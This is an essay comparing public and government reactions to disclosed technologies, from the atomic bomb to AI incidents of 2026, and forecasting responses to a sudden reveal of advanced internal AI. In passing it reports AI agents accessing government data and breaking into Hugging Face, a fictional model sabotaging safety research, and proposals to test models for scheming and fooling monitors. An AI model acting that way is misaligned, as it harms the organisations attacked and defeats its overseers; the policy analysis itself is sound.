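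On 29 September, the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and announced an accord with the AI industry. Vice-President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in Nextgov's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Nextgov also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

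By November Trump had stopped dismissing the danger of AI, but he still opposed binding rules. On 4 October he had announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

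By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most drastic was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. *Reason* magazine, which opposed the bill, explained that it would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It did not pass, and in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

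Politicians responded to the Axios report within a day. In *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Mills (2026) quotes four senators who demanded immediate action. Mark Kelly wanted "independent examiners in these companies, now", and Sanders repeated his call for a pause. Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to put the subject off until next year. None of the statements she quotes mentions the Riemann proof. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, *Newsweek* reported.

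### Why no binding federal rule followed

The November revelations had little time to affect legislation. By early December, only about two weeks had passed since Alpöge's announcement, and the sitting Congress had a few weeks left. Democrats had just won both houses for the term starting in January, so supporters of strict rules could expect more votes if they waited.

Congress had four and a half months to respond to the break-in, which is still a short time to pass a major law. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but saw no quick route to a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition. In Kingdon's terms, officials now recognised a problem and had many proposals, but political conditions did not favour action. The proposals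 also conflicted, ranging from a total ban to help for the industry. The coalition's letter shows that its members feared Congress would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one.

It is harder to explain why the White House did nothing binding, because it could move much faster. In June it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models three days after their release. Part of the reason is that OpenAI had shut down the prototype and paused some training before officials had to decide anything. The main victim had also publicly thanked the company, and no member of the public had obviously suffered.

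The contrast with June still looks bad for the administration, which gave Anthropic a binding order over a jailbreak but gave OpenAI none after its models broke into another company. An export order suited Anthropic's case better, because foreigners were using its models and nobody outside OpenAI was using the prototype. But the difference in treatment makes it somewhat more likely that politics, as well as security, motivated the June order.

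The Riemann proof gave officials even less to act on. It was a weak focusing event because only people who accepted something like Yudkowsky's argument saw harm in a theorem. The employees did describe a danger but pointed to no new accident, and no regulator had the evidence to judge whether they were right. Kelly proposed placing examiners inside the companies to give regulators that evidence.

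No binding federal rule had followed by 7 December, when Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still described a federal standard as a possible result of the midterm elections. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stressed that any bill would also have to survive a presidential veto, and hoped the threat would produce light rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a stricter law would need many Republican votes or for Trump to change his mind again.

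## What shaped backlash, legitimacy and regulation across the cases

Chinese officials ordered He Jiankui to stop three days after his work became public, while Britain took twelve years to pass a law on IVF. The table compares the cases on the factors most likely to explain such differences. Each interval runs from the reveal to the first binding rule issued by any of the governments already discussed.

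| Case | Route of disclosure | Who knew beforehand | Visible victims or beneficiaries | Rival in view | What could still be stopped | Time to first binding rule | Acceptance ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Official announcement | Senior officials, project scientists, Soviet spies | Japanese civilians; Americans glad the war was over | Soviet Union | Spread to other countries | 12 months | Unclear; 53% of Americans approved of the bombings in 1990 |
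| Sputnik, 1957 | Rival's demonstration | US intelligence; people who followed the subject | None | Soviet Union | Weapons in space | About 10 years (1967 treaty) | Yes |
| IVF, 1978 | Press reports, then the doctors | Anyone following the news since 1969 | Infertile couples | None | Treatment and embryo research | 12 years | Yes, as treatment |
| Dolly, 1997 | Press report, then a scientific paper | The Roslin team | Almost no patients for human cloning | None | Human cloning | 9 days | No, for human cloning |
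| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Press report, then the scientist | About 60 people outside the trial | Twin girls, never named | None | Further births | 3 days | Too early |
| NSA surveillance, 2013 | Leak | The agency, a secret court, some of Congress | Phone customers in general | Terrorists and hostile states | The collection itself | 8 months | Phone programme gone; Section 702 in force |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Product release | Specialists | Millions of users | Competing companies | Service in one country; stronger models | 4 months | Too early |
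| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Product release | Specialists | Users; Nvidia's shareholders | China | Official use, but not downloaded copies | 10 days | Too early |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Restricted release, after a leak | Partner firms, senior US officials | Banks and others at risk of attack | China | Access to the model | 66 days | Too early |
| Unreleased AI models, 2026 | Accident, a proof, employees' accounts | Company staff | Hugging Face | China | Release and further training | No federal rule after 4½ months | Too early |

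In the nine cases that have produced a rule, the median wait for it was four months. In the six fastest, an official or a court used an existing power. Clinton controlled federal research money, for instance, and Italy's Garante could enforce European privacy law. New legislation took longer, even within the same case. China's criminal law on embryo editing came more than two years after its order to He Jiankui, and Congress changed the phone-records programme over a year after the secret court did.

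The quick orders were also narrow or brief. Those against ChatGPT and Anthropic's models lasted only weeks, and Clinton's did not interrupt any existing project. A quick order therefore shows that someone already had the power to issue it, but it is weak evidence of how strictly the government controlled the technology.

The measured response time also depends on the starting date. A rule on phone records came nearly eight years after the first newspaper reports in 2006, and the export order against Anthropic came three days after the release of the models it covered.

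### When striking events lead to laws

Research on disasters helps explain why legislatures are slow to act. In *After Disaster*, Birkland credits public outrage at visible damage with the law that followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already highly polarised, so it is hard to say which of these reasons mattered more.

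A later book, Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*, adds conditions for policy change, including media attention, importance to a large part of the public, groups that campaign on the issue, and existing policy ideas. The Atomic Energy Act had all of these. IVF in 1978 had plenty of media attention, but no campaign for a law on clinics and no proposal ready.

The conditions are not enough to produce a major law, at least not within a few months. By autumn 2026 dozens of AI bills were before Congress, campaign groups were active and the public was worried, but Congress had passed no major law. Birkland also separates a change in how people understand a problem from a change in the law. Trump's move from calling AI's dangers a hoax to accepting "guardrails" was only a change in understanding.

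The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his finding that state and local governments sometimes learn from disasters, but rarely. Officials get another chance when hurricanes and earthquakes recur, whereas a new technology is usually revealed only once. Italy was an exception, as it issued a quick order against DeepSeek after its experience regulating ChatGPT.

### Rivals and spending

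Governments alarmed by a rival's success tend to spend more. Lehman reports that the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, rose by 271% in one year after Sputnik and by 964% in eight years. American missile submarines went on patrol in two years, whereas a new design would have taken seven or more. American politicians also talked mainly about winning after DeepSeek-R1.

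A technical feat does not cause alarm by itself. Lehman points out that by 2016 ten countries and several private companies had launched their own satellites, and Japan had brought back samples from an asteroid, without causing anything like the alarm of 1957. He thinks the reaction depends partly on how badly people think their own side has failed and whether it has a good response ready. In 1957 Americans thought their country had failed badly, and it had no good response ready.

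Rivalry can also lead to restraint, though more slowly. Lehman says that fear of Soviet missiles increased the pressure for a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958. Talks on the Outer Space Treaty began after the American astronaut John Glenn orbited the earth in 1962. The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic at first because it was ahead and saw little reason to accept limits. A joint space programme had to wait until Soviet plans to land people on the moon had run into trouble.

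In the three cases with no rival in view, governments withheld money, set up licences or imposed bans. The cases cannot show whether governments did so because there was no rival or because all three concern reproduction, which many people regard as morally special. Mythos fits the rivalry explanation better than it first appears to, because the one binding order was an export control, designed to keep the models from foreigners.

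### Visible benefits, visible harm and the judgement of peers

People accepted technologies whose benefits they could see, such as the bomb, which seemed to have ended the war, and IVF, which gave a couple a child. Visible harm predicted regulation much less reliably. Clinton restricted funding for human cloning although Dolly had hurt nobody, but no federal rule followed after OpenAI's models broke into a real company. Officials seem to have cared more about what a rule would disrupt than about whether the technology had already done harm.

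The opinion of other experts mattered more in some cases than in others. Many doctors and scientists disapproved of IVF before 1978, but the public liked it anyway, since anyone could understand what the Browns had gained. Few people could judge the gene-editing experiment for themselves, and He Jiankui's peers explained what was wrong with it within days. They also asked for action the Chinese government could take immediately and with little sacrifice. The scientists and executives who called for a pause in AI training in 2023 were asking companies to give up a great deal, and the companies did not pause.

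Experts had more influence over the content of laws. Scientists persuaded Congress to put civilians in charge of atomic energy, British researchers protected embryo research in the 1980s, and patient groups and scientists blocked a broad American cloning ban in 1998. In each case they were organised and had a particular clause to fight over.

### Do people resent the secrecy itself?

People dislike government secrecy, but they care more about results. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) tested this with three survey experiments in November 2018, each on about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about a foreign crisis, such as a dictator torturing his people, in which the United States helped the rebels. Each person saw one operation that the government had announced and one that it had kept completely secret. They rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale, then learned whether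 the operation had worked and rated the actions again.

Secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points before respondents knew the operation's outcome, but by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points once they knew it. Success raised approval by 1.2 points. When respondents read that military experts had thought secrecy would make no difference to the operation, it lowered approval more, by about 0.9 points before they knew the outcome and 0.5 afterwards. Across all of Myrick's models, success affected approval 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did.

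Public reaction also depends on why a government keeps a secret. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports an experiment in which people generally disliked secret talks. They were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely, and less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

These results fit the bomb and the NSA fairly well. Few Americans objected to wartime secrecy about a weapon that appeared to have brought victory. The phone-records programme, which official reviewers found inessential, was closer to Myrick's scenario in which secrecy achieved nothing. Approval of the government's data collection fell over the following months, but later disclosures could explain the drop equally well. The experiments also concerned foreign policy, so they are weak evidence of how people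 judge a private company that keeps secrets.

### Why secret information impresses people

Secrecy can even help the people who keep secrets. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) found in three experiments that people take secrecy as a sign of quality. *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research, describes two of the experiments.

In one experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser and decided whether to support four foreign politicians, based on one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. They rated the politicians 2.53 out of 5 on average when the unfavourable fact was labelled "secret", and 3.01 when the favourable fact was. In another experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers about a sale of military aircraft. Those who believed the National Security Council's paper had been classified rated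 its quality 8 out of 11, compared with 6.89 among those who believed it had always been public.

The remaining experiment tested whether secrecy also improves the reputation of decisions. The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, by two of the researchers, explains that people read a real 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Participants thought the council had acted more wisely if they believed the memo had been secret.

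*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) lists three sensible reasons the researchers proposed for this habit: secret information is sometimes better, people know from experience that secrets tend to be interesting, and governments treat secrets as valuable. The samples were small and the differences modest, but the effect may have helped the leaked Gaither Report persuade readers in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead, even though the report was partly guesswork.

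People may therefore resent learning that a government hid something, yet believe the hidden document more than a public one. Officials can take advantage of that belief by releasing a little secret information. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on military action and argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise support, because people infer that the policy is working.

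### Getting used to what already exists

People might also accept a fait accompli simply because it exists. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested whether people think better of a change once it takes effect. Its three studies compared opinions just before and just after a change that everyone knew was coming.

San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favorably than those surveyed just before. In Ontario, 248 smokers answered questions about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those surveyed again after the ban began said they had done a smaller share of their smoking in those places than they had first reported, while those surveyed again just before it began did not change their answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* suggests that smokers adjusted their memories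 to make the law less upsetting.

Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016 and shortly before and after Donald Trump's inauguration. Attitudes toward his presidency improved once he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The improvement coincided with a stronger feeling that the presidency was real. Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy overestimate the opposition it will meet, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

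This may help explain why Americans in 2013 judged the NSA's existing surveillance more favourably than hypothetical programmes. But it does not explain why approval of the surveillance fell within months, or why concern about AI rose in the year after ChatGPT's launch. Laurin measured changes over days or weeks, and people had been expecting all three events, whereas a reveal gives them no time to prepare.

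Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people accept a restriction on their freedom when it is certain and resist it when it might still fail. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more, a second read that the limits would definitely become law, and a third read that they would probably become law but still needed officials' votes. Compared with the students who read nothing more, those told the law was certain liked the idea more, and those told it still needed votes liked it less. The effects came from frequent drivers, whom lower limits would affect more.

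A second experiment, with 258 American residents, concerned a ban on using mobile phones while driving. People who thought the ban was certain said that phoning while driving mattered less to them, while those who thought there was even a small chance that officials would reject it said it mattered more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, so people were not just judging whether the ban was a good idea by how likely it was to take effect.

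If the same holds for technology, opposition should be stronger where something can still be stopped. Human cloning fits, because in 1997 nobody had cloned a person and governments could still try to prevent it. The bomb fits too, since nobody could undo Hiroshima. However, the comparison is loose, because a speed limit takes away a freedom that people already use, while most new technologies do not. The speed-limit study also had only about 25 people in each group, and one of its two main differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Laurin and colleagues warned that some changes may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to accept, even when the changes are certain to happen. Dolly fits the pattern less well, because she already existed and most Americans still called cloning animals wrong.

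Public reaction may also depend on whether people's attention is drawn to a restriction. In a follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. The secret court's orders on phone records attracted no opposition while hardly anyone knew of them. Newspapers then drew attention to the orders, which would be expected to provoke opposition.

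### Why states reveal some capabilities and hide others

Truman's announcement met with overwhelming approval, while Snowden's leak started a long fight. The route of disclosure may explain less of this difference than it appears to, because the people who hold a secret usually decide whether to announce it, and they do not choose at random.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine how states decide whether to conceal or reveal military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability can impress rivals and allies, but it may help an enemy defeat that capability. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when something else could do the same job and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

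Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), describes how the United States learned to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by building quieter submarines that would be harder to follow. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who did respond, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration disclosed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence messages, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The method was useful, but revealing it was less risky because it was hardly unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures.

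On this account, the atomic bomb was easy to announce because Japan had no defence against it. The NSA had more reason to hide its programmes, since the people it was watching could change their habits and companies could encrypt their data, as several did after 2013. Software flaws are an extreme case, because a flaw is worthless to an attacker once developers fix it. Anthropic announced Mythos because it wanted the flaws fixed, whereas an intelligence agency that wanted to use them would have kept quiet.

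Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that states can both reveal and conceal, by showing what a weapon does and hiding how it works. The Smyth Report did roughly this in 1945 when it described the bomb project but left out implosion. Holmes also doubts that a completely secret weapon will work well in war, since its users cannot practise with it under realistic conditions.

It is risky to attribute the reaction to how a technology was revealed. Governments tend to announce things they expect to benefit from, so leaked technologies are likely to be harder to defend in the first place. Many people would still have disliked the NSA's phone programme if a president had announced it at a press conference.

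### A secret that caused little stir

Public-key cryptography is a useful check because a government hid it for a quarter of a century and its disclosure caused little public reaction. Older codes require two people to agree on a secret key in advance. With public-key cryptography, anyone can lock a message using a key the recipient has published, and only the recipient can unlock it. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* calls the idea the foundation of most everyday security on the internet.

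Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography in the United States in 1976. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had already developed it at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, where they called it "non-secret encryption". Schneier (1998) recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis was inspired by a wartime telephone engineer's idea that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise.

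GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. In a mailing list post, *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), the cryptographer Matt Blaze called Ellis's account "the most interesting paper I've seen in a while". Diffie accepted that the British had made the same discovery independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

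So neither long secrecy nor an important technology is enough to cause a backlash. By 1997 the disclosure threatened nobody. It corrected the history of science but left legislators nothing to decide, because others had found the idea despite GCHQ's silence and people were already using a published version. By contrast, the GCHQ bulk surveillance that Snowden revealed sixteen years later was still running and affected millions of people.

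### Few cases, chosen for their fame

Ten cases are too few to support firm conclusions about so many possible causes. Most of the evidence is American, and the four AI cases influenced one another. Several causes also occur together, such as rivalry and military technology.

A worse problem is that people remember these cases because they caused a stir. Research on AI accidents has the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a database built from news reports contains too many prominent incidents and too few minor ones. For self-driving cars, the researchers could compare 75 incidents in the database with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing on public roads. They concluded that statistical models based on the news reports were inadequate for judging risk without expert help.

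No government requires reports of secretly built technologies. Many have probably come to light with as little fuss as GCHQ's invention, and others may still be secret. Famous cases therefore make backlash and new laws seem more common than they are. They may also make governments seem faster to act than they are, since people remember a quick ban more easily than an event officials ignored. A fair test would start from a complete list of what governments and companies had built in secret, and only they could supply it.

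## What the cases predict for a sudden disclosure of advanced AI

Claude Mythos and the unreleased models of late 2026 were partial versions of a sudden disclosure, in which people learn that a company or government already has an AI system far beyond anything they can use themselves. A bigger disclosure is plausible because companies gain a lot by using their best systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and Sam Altman's goal of a true automated AI researcher at OpenAI by March 2028. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, expected companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, possibly for as long as they use them.

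An invented example makes the predictions easier to state. In March 2027, an American AI company announces that for four months it has been using a model that does almost all of its AI research, much faster than its staff could. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The company has briefed a few federal officials about the model but does not plan to release it. As far as anyone knows, the model has harmed nobody.

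### The first week

Politicians would almost certainly demand action within a day or two, as four senators did after the Axios report in November 2026. Most people would hear the news. Over 90% of Americans had heard of satellites within a month of Sputnik, and of the first IVF baby within two weeks. Few people would panic, judging by the polls of 1946 and 1957.

The first polls about the company would be nearly useless, because the answers would depend heavily on how pollsters described the model, as they did with the NSA's phone programme.

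Officials would warn the industries most at risk, as they warned the banks on the day of the Mythos announcement. They might also issue an order like the export-control directive of June 2026, which came three days after Anthropic released the models it covered. That directive applied to the company's own foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt even a model used only inside the company. But this is a single precedent, and it involved a company already in dispute with the administration, so an order in the first week is possible rather than likely.

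### The first three months

Congress would hold hearings, as it began doing about seven weeks after Sputnik. State attorneys general would probably send subpoenas, as Alabama's did about five weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Other AI companies might admit to having similar systems, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

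At least one government issued a binding rule within the first three months in four of the ten cases, so a rule that fast is somewhat less likely than not. The kind of rule can be predicted with much more confidence. An official would use an existing power to impose a narrow rule, such as a limit on who may use the model. The company might then promise the government more access for testing in return for lifting the limit, as Anthropic did.

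Public opinion would probably turn against the company slowly, over months of further news, as it did against the NSA's data collection after Snowden's leak and against AI after ChatGPT's launch.

### The first two years

Congress passed a major law within two years of the atomic bomb, Sputnik and Snowden's leak, but not after the first IVF birth, Dolly or ChatGPT. All three laws dealt with the government's own programmes, while the three disclosures that produced no law involved doctors, scientists or companies. A law about a private company's model is therefore less likely than the overall record of three in six would suggest. Having a draft bill ready, as the War Department did in 1945, would help.

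If Congress acted, it would probably decide who supervises such systems and who may know about them. It would be unlikely to ban them, since almost nobody in Congress seriously proposed giving up the bomb. These predictions are weak, because six cases over eighty years are little evidence of what any particular Congress would do.

By the second year after the disclosure, other companies would probably have similar models. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, but DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed it. A law passed in that second year would have to cover several developers, including some abroad.

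### If the news came from a leak

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known forecast of a leak. In the story, researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. They write a memo, and in October 2027 a whistleblower gives it to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. America's allies are furious to learn that the United States had shown them only obsolete models. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an oversight committee that includes both government officials and company executives.

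Much of this fits the earlier cases. Allies were also angry after Snowden's leak, and existing powers, such as a contract, let a government act quickly. The 20% poll figure looks high, though. In October 1945, only 2% of Americans named control of the atomic bomb as the most important problem for the coming year. The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, defends a much lower figure, 4%, for an earlier stage of the story in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. It argues that the most frightening abilities would still be secret and that answers to this poll question hardly change, since even climate change had recently scored 1%. In the scenario, people also fear for their jobs, which could account for some of the rise to 20%.

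A leak would damage the company most if it included documents, which could serve as proof in court, as the Verizon order did against the NSA. The anonymous employees of November 2026 offered no such evidence. If documents leaked, the company would probably lose legitimacy and face a dispute lasting years. This prediction is only moderately firm, because builders tend to announce the work they can defend, so leaks often expose work they can't.

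### If it came from an accident or a rival state

After an accident, the company might restrain itself before any government did, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. An accident that killed people could lead to a very different response, but none of the ten cases began with one, so they give almost no guidance about what would follow.

The prediction is firmest if the system belongs to China. American politicians would try to speed up US developers, spend more, and restrict Chinese products. They moved in that direction after both Sputnik and DeepSeek-R1. Congress might also legislate faster, as it did after Sputnik, when it created NASA in less than ten months. The risk of exaggeration would be serious, because outsiders could not inspect the Chinese system and some of them would gain from overstating what it could do. Belief in the "missile gap" lasted for years under similar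 conditions.

### What the law would already require

By March 2027 California, New York and Illinois would have laws covering models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put extra duties on developers with annual revenue above about $500 million. New York's final version left out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

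| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
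| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle these risks | None in the Act | Staff who handle these risks |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, up to $3 million later | Up to $1 million at first, up to $3 million later |

None of the incident deadlines would apply to the March announcement, because having an extraordinary model is not a critical safety incident. The laws define such an incident as death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model's deception of its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in this way. The suspected sabotage in *AI 2027* fits the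 definition much better.

California's law also requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new model, but it defines deploying as making the model available to someone else. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly counts only external deployment, so the British government stays uninformed even though OpenBrain had promised to share its models before deployment.

The company would still have had to give state officials some information. Its published safety framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. After four months, at least one of the confidential summaries of those risks should have covered the new model. California lets only staff with a specific need to know see these summaries, and it exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even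 the legislators who receive incident reports may see redacted versions. A few state officials could therefore know about the model well before the public did, and the state could not easily claim that the announcement had surprised it.

An employee who warned the public would have limited protection. California protects staff responsible for managing AI risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with it. The law does not mention journalists, so it would not protect the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, who leaks to the press.

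State laws would do even less about a government project. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. State laws also might not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets.

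The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. It calls for a report on each model that describes how the company has used it, including to develop other models (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). But Kwon and Casper find that these detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators would mainly have the company's general safety framework, although the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life.

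### What researchers say is missing

Stix and colleagues wrote before any of the state laws had passed, when there seemed to be no rules for internal use. They examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could often be read to include internal use. They recommended that companies test a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, before their staff start using it. They also recommended that companies limit who can use the model, set up a board to oversee its use, share safety information with selected officials, and prepare emergency plans with governments. The emergency plans would help most in the first week after a reveal. California's law requires developers to describe how they would respond to an incident, but not to plan the response with the government.

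Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in newer laws. First, the scope is unclear. California and New York require developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Second, the laws rely on reports at fixed times, while a company may continuously retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems. Third, regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

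Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits should narrow the information gap. But they will mainly test whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

Charnock and colleagues offer the most practical proposal, a list of questions for developers about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The questions include how much of the company's computing power internal models use, how long they work without human direction, what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can fool the systems that monitor it. The list also covers models that the company sells, if staff use them for sensitive work such as training new models. The researchers suggest updating benchmark scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major update.

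There is some evidence that outside scrutiny of this kind works. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Would a rival state attack?

Instead of racing to catch up, a rival might attack the leading country's AI project, which would be more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let another get far ahead in AI, because the leader could either lose control of its system and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the rest. Rivals trying to disable the project could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since data centres are hard to defend, a country should expect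 rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and this should deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This kind of deterrence works best when rivals can detect a project before it is finished. In the March example the model already exists, and if the company has copies elsewhere, destroying one data centre would not get rid of it. Sabotage would achieve less, but a frightened government might think it had little time left to act. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to allow inspections and say in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, which would reduce the danger of such surprises.

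Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the standoff would be stable. The standoff depends on countries being able to see and sabotage each other's projects. Both are probably possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the risk of war in this situation as high. They would rather have countries build a shared ability to halt dangerous AI development.

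The historical cases give little support to the sabotage argument. After Hiroshima, Stalin concentrated on building his own bomb, and the United States did not attack the Soviet programme. Hendrycks and colleagues can point out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though the United States did not go through with it. After an AI reveal, spying and covert cyberattacks seem quite likely because they are cheap and deniable, while bombing seems much less likely.

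### How far the bomb is a guide

The common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb has limits. Hatz lists several differences that researchers have pointed out: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it is improving exceptionally fast, and people don't agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still needed uranium and factories after its spies obtained designs for the bomb. Because the AI would be privately owned, Congress would have to impose rules on a company, while in 1946 it was deciding what to do with the government's own weapon. AI also develops so quickly that a law could be out of date before it took effect.

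A broad ban on AI would be very disruptive because more than a billion people already use it, whereas nobody depended on the atomic bomb in August 1945. A rule limited to the unreleased model would take nothing away from those users, which is one reason to expect narrow rules.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks the nuclear comparison is better than critics claim. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three capable companies worldwide, while each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has at least six manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed. The argument also concerns controlling AI before training, whereas a sudden disclosure would come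 afterwards. Governments could still limit the chips available for running the model or training its successor.

Hatz argues that the nuclear record can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it includes failures to avoid. According to one work in her review, the Baruch Plan shows that rivals will reject any agreement that locks in one country's advantage, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. An American offer to negotiate just after the March announcement would face the same problem as the Baruch Plan, so a quick international agreement is unlikely.

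### Disclosing early without starting a race

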